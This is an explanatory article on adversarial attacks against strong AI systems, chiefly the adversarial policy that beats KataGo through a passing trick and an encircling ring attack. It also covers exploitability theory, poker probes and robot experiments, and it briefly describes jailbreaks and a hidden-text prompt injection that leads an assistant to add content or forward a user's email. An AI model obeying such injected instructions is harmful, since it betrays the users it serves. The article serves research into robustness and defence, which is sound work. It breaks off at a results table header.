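# How Narrowly Optimised Attackers Defeat Capable AI Systems

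## What does it mean for a weak attacker to beat a strong system?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Computer programs have played it better than the best humans since about 2016. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is superhuman. The same program loses to human amateurs, and it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, roughly novice level, on a public Go server.

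The result belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how automated systems learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. People came to the field from both computer security and machine learning, and they have never quite agreed on a vocabulary.

### The target and its adversary

The target system is the automated system under attack, which papers about games tend to call the victim. A targeted adversary is a human or program that prepares solely to make that one system fail. It need not be good at the task the system performs. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and researchers call an attacker an adversarial policy when it is a trained agent that acts in the same environment as its target and under the same rules. The Go attacker is an adversarial policy, and like any other player, it can only place a stone or pass.

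Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) note in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* that researchers have used "adversary" to mean something that makes its target fail, escapes an observer's notice, or is specific to one target. Their own definition requires only that the target fail. A champion who beats a beginner would meet that definition, so it is too broad to capture what is odd about the Go result. A targeted adversary must therefore also be specific to its target. It does not have to be subtle, since the Go attacker plays visibly poor moves from the opening onwards and still wins.

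The word "targeted" has other uses in this literature. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's history, uses it for attacks on a particular set of inputs or a particular user, and notes that other authors use it for attacks that aim for one particular wrong answer. Here, a targeted adversary is one that targets a particular system, and it may do either of these things or neither.

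A system's average-case performance is its mean score on the inputs that come up in ordinary use, and its worst-case performance is its lowest score on any input an attacker can submit. A rare failure barely changes the mean but can determine the minimum. Suppose a spam filter misjudges one message in 10,000, making it 99.99% accurate in ordinary use. A spammer who finds one of the misjudged messages can send it a million times, and the filter will misjudge every copy.

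*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses "accuracy" for average-case performance and "robustness" for worst-case performance. The two can rank systems differently. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories), plotting the accuracy of each as the attack on it grows stronger. The classifier that does better without an attack does worse once the attack has some force, so a buyer who compares ordinary test scores would pick the less robust one. Their plot also shows that the worst case depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. An attacker might be allowed to change each pixel of an image by a small amount, while in Go an attacker can play any sequence of legal moves.

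### How a Go program chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, compare the network to a human player's intuition and the search to a human player's simulation. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. To add a position, it follows moves down the tree from the current position, favouring those that have led to good results so far and those that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. The network then evaluates the new position, and the search uses that estimate to update the average for every move that led there. When the search reaches its limit, the program generally plays the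 move it explored most.

The search budget is the number of positions, or visits, that the system examines before each move. With no search, the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked plays about as well as a top-100 European player. They estimate that with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

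KataGo learned Go by playing very many games against itself, a method called self-play. Its developers trained the network to imitate the moves that the search chose and to predict the winner. Improving the network improves the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from.

### Stronger players and intruders

One way to beat KataGo would be to play better Go. The crudest version of this, which Wang and colleagues call a degenerate attack, is to train KataGo for longer than the copy it will face, or give it more visits. They would also hesitate to call it an attack if a new training method produced a stronger player with a fraction of the computing, though such a method would be important. To rule out these cases, they tracked how much computing the attacker used in training and in play, as well as how often it won. They also looked for non-transitivity, a loop in which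 the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats some ordinary player, and the ordinary player beats the attacker. This is the best evidence that the attacker is exploiting a weakness in one opponent, because an attacker that won through superior skill would beat the ordinary player too. In the Go experiments, one of the researchers, a novice at the game, completed the loop by beating the attacker.

An intruder can win without playing by breaking the software around the model, for example by stealing a password or editing the file that records the score. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies and limit their own to attacks on what a system has learned. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction when discussing a rival attack, in which Lan and colleagues made KataGo play badly at low visits by adding two chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object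 that an attacker who could force a move on an opponent could simply make the opponent resign.

Poisoning is a more borderline case. The attacker slips doctored examples into a system's training data so that the trained system has a flaw the attacker knows about. This is adversarial machine learning by any definition, but the poisoner creates the weakness, whereas the Go attacker found one that nobody had put there.

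### What the attacker has to work with

Attackers differ in how much of the target they can see. An attacker with what security researchers call white-box access knows everything about the target, including its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training has adjusted. This attacker can calculate which small change to an input will push the output furthest in the wrong direction. Others have to find such changes by trial and error.

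Casper and colleagues tested how much access to a target's internals helps an adversarial policy. They trained 20 agents to play a simulated football game, then trained attackers against each of them. Some attackers saw only the pitch, while others, called white-box attackers, also received the target's internal activations, the intermediate numbers its network computes when making a decision. The white-box attackers did as well after 5 million steps of training as the others did after 50 million. The benefit was smaller against GPT-2, a small language model, where white-box attackers learned faster but the others had caught up by the end. Casper and colleagues count this access as an advantage for the defence, because the people who have it are usually the system's developers.

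More often an attacker has query access, meaning it can send a system inputs and see the outputs but cannot see the weights. Any customer of a commercial AI service has some form of this access. An attacker can work with the system's answers alone, but the search is easier if the outputs also include its confidence in each possible answer. Recent methods for fooling classifiers this way typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The Go attack relied on a generous form of query access, in which the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position as often as it liked while KataGo stayed fixed. Anyone who can run their own copy of a program has the same access, and KataGo is free to download.

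The attacker with the least access cannot query the target at all, or not often enough to learn much, and has to practise on a similar system. Biggio and Roli describe the usual procedure, in which the attacker collects data like the target's training data, trains a substitute on it, develops an attack against the substitute, and then tries that attack on the target. They are sceptical of claims that an attack needed "zero knowledge", because someone attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows at least that it was trained on pictures of animals.

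An attack transfers when it works on a system other than the one it was developed on. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who got past ProofPoint's commercial email filter by training an imitation of it and applying what they learned to the original. The Go attack also transfers, though weakly when the attacking program plays unaided, winning a few per cent of games against two other superhuman programs that it never played in training.

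### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is prepared in advance and left unchanged, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence it faces. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference. KataGo's developers had added positions from the Go attack to its training, a defence known as adversarial training, and the defended program never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the defended program, and it won most of its games again. Anyone who had tested only the fixed attack would have concluded that the defence worked. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of this mistake in the field: researchers published defences after testing them on weak attackers, and stronger attackers soon broke them.

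Test results are usually given as an attack success rate, which means little unless the reader knows what it counts. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and succeeds once on each of 50 tasks, the success rate is 5% of attempts or 50% of tasks.

A common attack on language models, the programs behind chatbots, is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer forbids. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to swear. The model refuses when a user asks for a rude limerick in plain English, but writes one when the user makes the same request in Morse code. Vassilev and colleagues list Morse code among several disguises that work because the model can understand the disguised request, but the request falls outside the examples on which the model learned to refuse.

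In prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party and the victim is the user. The attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. For example, a web page might include white text on a white background instructing any AI model to end its summary with a pancake recipe. A reader who asks an assistant to summarise the page then gets the recipe as well. This can happen because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and can confuse the two. The taxonomy calls this indirect prompt injection, because in "direct" prompt injection the user types the instructions. The recipe is harmless, but an assistant that can send email might find an instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger.

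### Early attacks on learned classifiers

This pattern predates attacks on chatbots and Go programs. Early spam filters learned from examples which words tend to appear in junk mail, and at first they worked well. Spammers soon got around them by adding harmless words to a message or breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Once filters could handle these tricks, spammers began, around 2005, to put the text inside images, where word filters could not detect it. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then covered the images in random noise. Biggio and Roli note the irony that the results resembled the distorted letters websites use to keep spam programs out.

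Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave this contest a mathematical form. Until then, they observed, nearly all methods for learning from data had assumed that the data would take no notice of the learner. They treated classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and rewards. In the filter they studied, every word adds to or subtracts from a message's spam score, and the filter blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Let g be the amount by which a message exceeds that threshold. Each change i that the spammer could make lowers the score by some amount dᵢ and costs the spammer wᵢ. The spammer's best plan is to choose the set of changes that

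minimises Σ wᵢ, subject to Σ dᵢ ≥ g,

and to send the altered message only if the total cost is less than the gain from getting it through. Adding the word "meeting" might lower the score a little at almost no cost. Deleting the name of the product might lower it a lot, and lose the sale. Once the spammer's plan is known, the classifier can calculate its own best reply, and in experiments on spam the filters that did so could greatly outperform filters trained in the standard way.

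The calculation assumes that each side knows everything about the other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about this kind of simple, additive filter to attack it. They gave efficient methods for doing so and showed that they worked on real spam data.

Attacks on image classifiers came next. According to Vassilev and colleagues, two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks in 2013. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate how the output would shift if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, then adjust all the pixels together in the most damaging direction. The changes can be too small for a person to see, yet the network will assign the picture to a category the attacker chose. The finding drew so much attention that many later papers date the field from it. Biggio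 and Roli, who had worked on spam and malware for a decade, set out to correct that account.

Those classifiers were good, but few people would have called them superhuman. The adversarial policies that preceded the Go attack mostly beat agents that played simulated robot contests at below human level. Such weaknesses might still have disappeared once systems became capable enough, and Gleave and colleagues report that some people thought they would. But KataGo was already far better than any human at Go when Wang and colleagues attacked it.

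## Why can a strong player still be easy to exploit?

A player's worst result in a game comes against the opponent best suited to beating it. Even in rock-paper-scissors, this result can be far worse than the player's average.

### Best responses and exploitability

Take a player who chooses rock in 50% of rounds, paper in 30% and scissors in 20%, at random, and never changes. This player is the target. A win earns one point, a loss costs one, and a tie scores nothing, so the game is zero-sum: whatever one player gains, the other loses. Three very simple opponents would get these results against the target:

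| Opponent | Rounds won | Rounds lost | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 20% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Always paper | 50% | 20% | +0.3 |
| Always scissors | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against one given, fixed opponent. If u(σ, π) is the average score of strategy σ against strategy π, then a best response b(π) is any strategy for which

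u(b(π), π) = max over σ of u(σ, π).

Against this target the best response is always-paper. Mixing in some rock or scissors would only lower the score.

The value of a zero-sum game, v, is the average score when both sides play perfectly. Rock-paper-scissors treats its players alike, so its value is zero. The exploitability of a strategy is how much a best response wins against it beyond that value:

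exploitability(π) = u(b(π), π) − v.

For the target, this is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 points a round. A player who picks each hand a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, because every opponent wins, ties and loses equally often. If both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. *Empirical Analysis of Fictitious Play for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Games* (2020) notes that in a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy wins or ties on average against any opponent.

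That is a guarantee against losing, but it can be a poor way to win. Against someone who always plays scissors, the one-third player averages zero points a round, while the target, despite its faults, averages 0.2.

The target plays too much rock, so it beats always-scissors and loses to always-paper, even though always-scissors beats always-paper every time. The Go result follows the same pattern, with the attacker as always-paper, KataGo as the target and the amateur as always-scissors. Always-paper is a hopeless strategy in general, and it wins here only because this opponent overplays rock.

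Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any two-player zero-sum game that treats its players alike splits into a transitive part, which a rating for each player captures, and a cyclic part that no rating can capture. For the three players in the loop, each player's rating is its average score against all three, including a tie with itself. Always-scissors gets +0.27, the target −0.03 and always-paper −0.23. Going by the ratings, always-paper should lose to the target by 0.2 a round, but it wins by 0.3. The difference of 0.5 is the cyclic part, and it is the same in all three pairings.

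Elo ratings, which rank chess and Go players, give each player a single number, so they can't represent cycles like rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can be sure of having found every cycle either, because, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, a player who looks dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members have not been seen yet. For example, rock would look worthless to someone who had only seen it played against paper, because they wouldn't know that it beats scissors.

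### The advantage of moving second

Suppose now that each player must settle on a single hand, and that one of them has to show it first. The second player wins every time. The order matters in the same direction in every zero-sum game:

max over σ of min over π of u(σ, π) ≤ min over π of max over σ of u(σ, π).

On the left side, the player who wants a high score commits first and the opponent replies, while on the right side the order is reversed. To prove the inequality, let σ* be the best commitment for the player who wants a high score, and let π* be the opponent's best commitment. The worst score σ* can get is at most its score against π*, which is at most the score of the best reply to π*. In rock-paper-scissors, if each player must choose a single hand, the left side is −1 and the right side is +1.

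John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game where the players may randomise, the highest average payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest average payoff the other can hold them to. This payoff is called the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can announce that they will choose each move with probability one third without giving the opponent an advantage, because the opponent still can't predict the next move.

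So a player can safely reveal its strategy if it has the right one. The target in the example has revealed the wrong one, and most deployed AI systems are in a similar position. Developers train, freeze and release them, and an attacker chooses a strategy afterwards. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai et al., 2024) gives the example of a manufacturer that sells teams of robots or drones. The manufacturer freezes their policies because a drone that experiments in flight may crash, and months or years can pass between updates. Until the next update, an attack that works on one customer's machines works on every customer's.

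Freezing the target also makes the attacker's problem easier. Ma and colleagues prove, for contests between two teams of agents, that once one team's policy is fixed, the other can treat it as part of the environment. The game then becomes an ordinary optimisation problem. Playing against the rock-paper-scissors target is like choosing among three slot machines that pay −0.1, +0.3 and −0.2 on average. The attacker doesn't need to understand the rules or guess what the target is thinking, because thirty pulls on each machine will usually show that the second one, paper, is best. If the target were learning too, paper would stop winning once the target had adapted to it.

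Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that a safe strategy exists, but a real defender still has to find it. A computer can solve a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the game's size, but that is little help with Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weak spots because nobody can compute optimal play, but they did not know how hard those weak spots would be to find.

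In Go, both players see the whole board, so a perfect player would not need to randomise its moves. It could publish its reply to every position without giving its opponent an advantage. Predictability is dangerous for KataGo because it plays imperfectly, and an attacker can exploit the same mistake repeatedly.

The theorem also covers only two players with exactly opposed interests. Bank fraud may not meet that condition, because the bank may lose far more, in lawsuits and lost customers, than the thief gains. When there are three or more players, or when one side's losses don't equal the other's gains, an equilibrium is much harder to compute, and following it no longer guarantees a player anything against an opponent who does something else.

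Even where the theorem applies, the value it guarantees may be poor. If the rules forbid one player to choose paper, that player's best mixture is two-thirds rock and one-third scissors, which still loses an average of a third of a point per round to a good opponent. The guarantee also covers only averages. A player who chooses each move with probability one-third loses an average of one round in three to any opponent, which is acceptable when each round is worth a point but not when a single loss empties an account.

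### What self-play guarantees

KataGo trained by playing against itself, so in a sense it spent its whole training looking for ways to beat itself. Theory gives some reason to expect this to produce a player that is hard to exploit. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) cites the proof that the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

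Fictitious play can repair the rock-paper-scissors target. Suppose the target starts with a record of 100 rounds in its usual proportions and plays against a copy of itself with the same record. The best response to that record is paper, so both copies play paper. After 51 rounds the record contains so much paper that scissors does better. They play scissors for 93 rounds, then rock for 96. The average strategy's exploitability starts at 0.30 and falls to 0.21, 0.13 and 0.10 by the ends of the three runs. It keeps falling towards zero, but each step takes longer than the one before. In practice fictitious play converges "at an extremely slow rate", according to *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020).

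A simpler kind of self-play takes less computation because it trains only against the latest version of the player, not earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the player never gets better. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this method implicitly assumes that a new version that beats the last one must also beat all the earlier ones.

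Heinrich and Silver's experiments show how much an agent's long-term record of its own play matters. They trained agents on Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker with six cards and two rounds of betting, where exploitability is easy to compute exactly. Each agent had two neural networks. The first learned a best response to the other agents, and the second learned to imitate the average of the first's past behaviour. The agents reduced their exploitability to 0.06, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. When Heinrich and Silver replaced the long-term record with a window of recent play, their method also diverged.

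KataGo was exploitable even though Go should be a safer case than poker. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes cycling as a danger in games with hidden information or payoffs that are not zero-sum, but reports that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where everything is visible. The most likely explanation is that real learners differ from the ones in the proofs. Convergence proofs for relatives of fictitious play allow the learner's replies to be approximate at first, but require them to approach true best responses in the limit. Real training stops long before any limit, and Ma and colleagues observe that self-play cannot guarantee an equilibrium in finite time. A practical learner also finds only some improvement on a close copy of itself at each step.

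An agent that trains against close copies of itself also sees only a narrow range of play. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that an opponent can take the agent outside that range with legal moves, deliberately or by playing badly. An agent that trains only against strong opponents gets little practice at punishing such moves, because strong opponents rarely choose them.

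### Do cycles fade as players get stronger?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become rare among strong players. If they were common, winning a championship would be weak evidence of overall strength. They proposed that in games people play for pleasure, the strategies form a spinning top when stacked by strength, with the width at each height showing how much strategies of that strength beat each other in loops. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle, where a player's style can decide the result, and narrow again near perfect play.

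"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains, at intermediate levels of skill, a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each of which beats the next. The proof uses strategies that open by encoding a serial number in stones on one half of the board. When two of them play, each reads the other's number and looks up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and the designated loser throws the game. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. Nobody would play Go this way, and the proof doesn't settle what happens among the strongest strategies.

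Czarnecki and colleagues tested real games by sampling agents. For every game except StarCraft, they built about 1,000 agents from standard search programs, varying how far the programs searched and the random numbers they used, and played them all against one another. The StarCraft agents came from an existing training project. The spinning top appeared in every real game they tried, although they used a 3×3 board for Go. None of the search-based agents had been trained to beat a particular opponent, so those samples were unlikely to include a targeted adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm may settle on weak strategies that meet its immediate goal, and they mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

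The Go attack is hard to fit into this picture. In the simplest version of the theory, strategies lie in layers, and everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one, so a cycle has to fit inside a single layer. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so all four would have to share a layer. Czarnecki and colleagues say that real games are not so tidy. In their fuller theory they compare groups of strategies, so a single upset does not contradict it.

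The spinning top hypothesis must be partly true, because nothing beats perfect play, so strategies that beat one another in cycles must disappear at that level. But a superhuman program may still be far from perfect play. Czarnecki and colleagues expected learners to need less variety in their training opponents as they grew stronger, but KataGo's blind spot suggests otherwise.

### Measuring exploitability in games too large to solve

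Computing exploitability exactly can require going through every position in a game. Researchers have done this for limit hold'em, a form of two-player poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁴ decision points. In no-limit hold'em, players can bet as many chips as they have, and there are more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. For years, developers of no-limit programs could compare their programs only by holding tournaments.

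Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to get a lower bound on how much a best response could win against a program, and it takes little computation. Their probe plays ordinary hands against a program whose strategy it can look up. It begins by treating each pair of cards the opponent might hold as equally likely. After every action by the opponent, it looks up how probable that action would have been with each pair and updates the odds by Bayes' rule. To choose its own action, it calculates for each bet how often the opponent would fold and how often the probe would win if nobody bet again, then takes the option with the best average return. The probe never plans past its next action, but it plays legal poker, so a true best response must win at least as much.

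In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, one-on-one matches between the top three programs were all decided by no more than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). A player who folds every hand loses 750 on the same scale. Lisý and Bowling's probe won more than 3,180 from each of the four competition programs they tested, including the second- and third-placed programs from 2016. Against its worst opponent, each of the four would have lost less by folding every hand.

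Most of the weakness came from a shortcut the developers used to make the game small enough to solve: they grouped similar hands and had the program treat each group as one hand. The probe did not group hands, so it could profit from the differences within each group. This hardly mattered in the competition because the leading programs all used the same shortcut. Slumbot, the runner-up, had beaten third-placed Act1 but was easier to exploit. The probe's best results were about 4,020 against Slumbot and 3,300 against Act1.

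These numbers depend a great deal on how the probe plays, so an attacker's failure is weak evidence that the target is safe. With 56 bet sizes available from the first round of betting, the probe won 763 a hand from Slumbot. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round, so that it had more information before risking its chips, it won 3,763. They also tried it on a program that did not group its cards but used only a few bet sizes. Restricted to those same bets, the probe lost 536, although an exact calculation showed that a best response would have won 90.

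Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rules with learning. They froze the target and trained a neural network with search to beat it, using the target's own policy to generate its replies during the search. In games small enough to calculate a perfect best response, the trained attacker usually won at least 95% of what that response would have won. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, it won 1,259. This was more than the older probe won when it could bet from the start, but much less than the probe won by waiting to bet.

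The attacker's training run also shows how hard a weakness is to find, which exploitability does not measure. In Leduc hold'em, folding every hand has an exploitability of 1. A half-finished attempt at an equilibrium strategy had almost the same exploitability, 1.01, but the attacker took longer to learn to beat it.

Timbers and colleagues trained two Go-playing replicas of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, which differed in how their networks learned to judge positions. The weaker replica won only 23% of its games against the stronger one. But the trained attacker beat the weaker replica in about 20% of games and the stronger one in about 40%. The stronger player was therefore easier to exploit, the same reversal that Biggio and Roli described with two hypothetical classifiers.

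*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) found a similar gap in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. The champion program, ByteRL, plays without any search, and a trained attacker won 90.1% of its games against it. Rubin also tested two versions of an agent that searches before each turn. They scored 50.5% and 56.6% against ByteRL, so they were about as strong or slightly stronger, but the same kind of attack won only 61.9% and 69.3% of games against them. The comparison is rough, because the agents knew their opponent's deck in the attack tests but had to guess it in the matches against ByteRL. More search was not always safer, since the attack won 69.3% of games against the agent that considered more possible opposing hands.

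In Go, the attacker improved greatly when Timbers and colleagues raised the difficulty in steps, starting with a replica that ran one simulation per move and increasing this to 800 as the attacker learned. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% at 800 visits. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players alternate colours, the value of Go is zero and a 65% win rate is worth 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 points a game. The replica was therefore at least as exploitable as the rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock too often. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica at 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional, and possibly better than any human.

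## How was a superhuman Go program beaten by a player that loses to amateurs?

The method that beat KataGo came from experiments with simulated robots. Researchers at OpenAI had trained robots in pairs to play simple physical games, each robot practising against randomly chosen earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues stopped those robots from learning any further and trained new opponents to beat them (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019).

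### Robots that won by falling over

In one of the games, You Shall Not Pass, a two-legged runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Another is a penalty shootout, and a third is a sumo match in which the first robot to fall loses. The attacker could play any number of games against its target but had no access to the target's weights or activations. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, so its training did not reward running, blocking or wrestling for their own sake. It trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the 680 million or more that its target had trained for. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

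The trained blocker won 86% of its games, while an ordinary blocker won 47% against the same runner. The trained blocker never stood up or touched the runner. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over too. In the sumo match, a robot that lies down loses, so the attackers learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three wrestlers fell over trying to tackle its attacker in 88% of matches. Attackers won only 62% and 45% of matches against the other two, less than ordinary opponents did.

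Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner would collapse in front of anything unfamiliar. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. They also blinded the runner by replacing its information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. This raised an ordinary blocker's share of wins from 47% to 78%, but the blinded runner won 99% of games against the attacker. So the attacker had been winning because of what the runner saw, not by getting in its way.

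This is a rock-paper-scissors loop, which Gleave (2020) calls surprising in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, because professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runner, the new attacker won at least as often as the first one had, by lying where the runner would trip over it. Gleave takes the change of method as a sign that the retrained runner was harder to confuse.

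A two-legged robot is easy to topple, and Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can often win a game against one by causing small changes in its movements. They chose KataGo for their own attack because they expected a superhuman program trained by self-play to be unusually hard to exploit.

### Training an attacker for Go

Michael Dennis, who had worked on the robot experiments, built a Go position by hand that KataGo plays badly. Black can win simply by connecting two of its groups as soon as White plays between them, but when KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black 40% of the time. The position helped inspire the project, but it proved little about real games because it might never arise in a game against KataGo. An attacker would have to start from an empty board and steer the game into a position that KataGo misjudged.

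The attacker in the Go experiments had only query access to KataGo. Its own network started with random weights, so it had no skill at Go to begin with. The network was also small, and evaluating a position took about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's strongest network needed. Wang and colleagues had the attacker play repeatedly against a frozen KataGo and trained the attacker only on its own turns, because training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

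Like KataGo, the attacker searches ahead before it moves. On its own turns, the search explores the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions already explored after move c, and p(c) is the probability that the attacker's network gives to the move. N is the number of positions explored so far from the current one, and n(c) is the number explored after move c, counting only those where it is the attacker's turn or the game has ended. The first term favours moves with good results so far, and the second, weighted by the constant α, favours exploration.

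On the opponent's turns, an ordinary search uses this formula with the players' roles reversed, which assumes that the opponent looks for the move that hurts the searcher most. An attacker that assumed this would miss traps that usually work against KataGo. Suppose a trap wins unless KataGo replies at one particular point, and KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of 5%. An ordinary search would find the reply and reject the trap. The attacker's search instead runs KataGo's own network at each of KataGo's turns and draws a move at random from the resulting probabilities, so its estimate reflects that the trap works 19 times in 20. It therefore approximates a best response to KataGo rather than perfect play.

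The attacker's prediction is exact only when KataGo does not search. The researchers could also simulate KataGo's full search at each of its turns, but this multiplied the attacker's computation by KataGo's number of visits, so they mostly used the prediction without search. This lost the attacker some games. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and in five of those it had reached a winning position and then let KataGo escape. When the researchers had the attacker simulate some of KataGo's search in those five positions, it found the right move in all of them. Simulating ten visits was enough in two.

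Training was also hard to start, because a network with random weights will lose nearly every game to KataGo, and a long run of defeats contains little information about how to win. The attacker was trained with KataGo's own method, which helped because it also teaches a network to predict things like who will own each point at the end, so the network can learn something from a game it loses. The attacker also followed a curriculum, a series of opponents of increasing strength. KataGo's developers had published networks from throughout its training, and the attacker began against an early one and moved on to the next opponent when it was winning more than half its games. For the more powerful of the two attacks, the curriculum had 28 stages. The first eleven used successively later networks without search, and the rest used the strongest network with search, doubling the visits per move at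 each stage from 2 to 131,072.

### The passing trick

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Under the Tromp-Taylor scoring rules, which a computer can apply without judgement, each player then gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection surrounded only by their stones. Empty areas that touch both colours count for neither player.

The first successful attacker took one corner of the board and scattered a few weak stones across the rest, which it left to KataGo. KataGo could easily have captured these stones but passed instead. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. The attacker scored its corner, while KataGo scored nothing for the empty space in its much larger area because the attacker's stones were still there.

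Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games, and KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After KataGo's final move, its network predicted a win by an average of 134.5 points, but it was one move from losing by an average of 86. Overall, the attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a type of graphics processor. Training KataGo took at least 15,881 such days, so the attacker used at most 0.13% as much computing.

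The trick stops working once KataGo searches even a little, because a short search shows that the attacker can answer a pass with another pass. *Pass attack*, a page of sample games from FAR AI, where several of the team worked, puts the limit at around eight visits per move. The attacker still won 88% of games at eight visits, but only by simulating KataGo's search in full. At 16 visits, it won 8%.

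The researchers patched KataGo to stop the attacker from learning the same trick again. The patched program could not pass until its only remaining moves were inside territory that the opponent could not take even with an unlimited number of moves in a row. The attacker lost all 1,000 of its games against this version. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, since the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither program used search.

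But the patch created a new weakness. In some Go positions, whoever plays first in a certain area loses stones, so both players should pass. The patched program could not pass, so it played there and lost the stones. In a side experiment, an attacker learned to set up these positions consistently. It beat the patched program but lost to the original.

### The encircling attack

The main attack on the patched program depends on capturing stones. A player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. These points are called the group's liberties. KataGo badly overestimates the safety of a large group that forms a closed ring, apparently because its network miscounts the group's liberties.

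The attacker first places a small group in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. The attacker then builds a loose wall outside the ring, trapping it between the wall and the small group inside. Finally, the attacker fills the ring's liberties one by one. KataGo has plenty of time to save the ring, often with an obvious move, but it plays elsewhere until rescue is impossible. The ring contains so many stones that capturing it decides the game.

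In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, the attacker opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The attacker started the small inner group at move 20 and began to surround KataGo's stones at move 74, which took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, and the expert thought that a person who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move. In a typical game, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% for most of the game and drops sharply just before the capture, often only one move before.

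The attacker took a long time to learn this strategy. Partway through its training, it trapped large groups of any shape, which beat KataGo without search but almost never worked at 4,096 visits. Those traps closed quickly enough for KataGo's search to reach the capture. Against stronger searches, the attacker learned to set traps that took longer to close. In 25 wins by an earlier version of the attacker against KataGo at 1,600 visits, mostly by rings, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape. In 25 wins by the final version against KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

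The final attacker, using 600 visits per move, had these results against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
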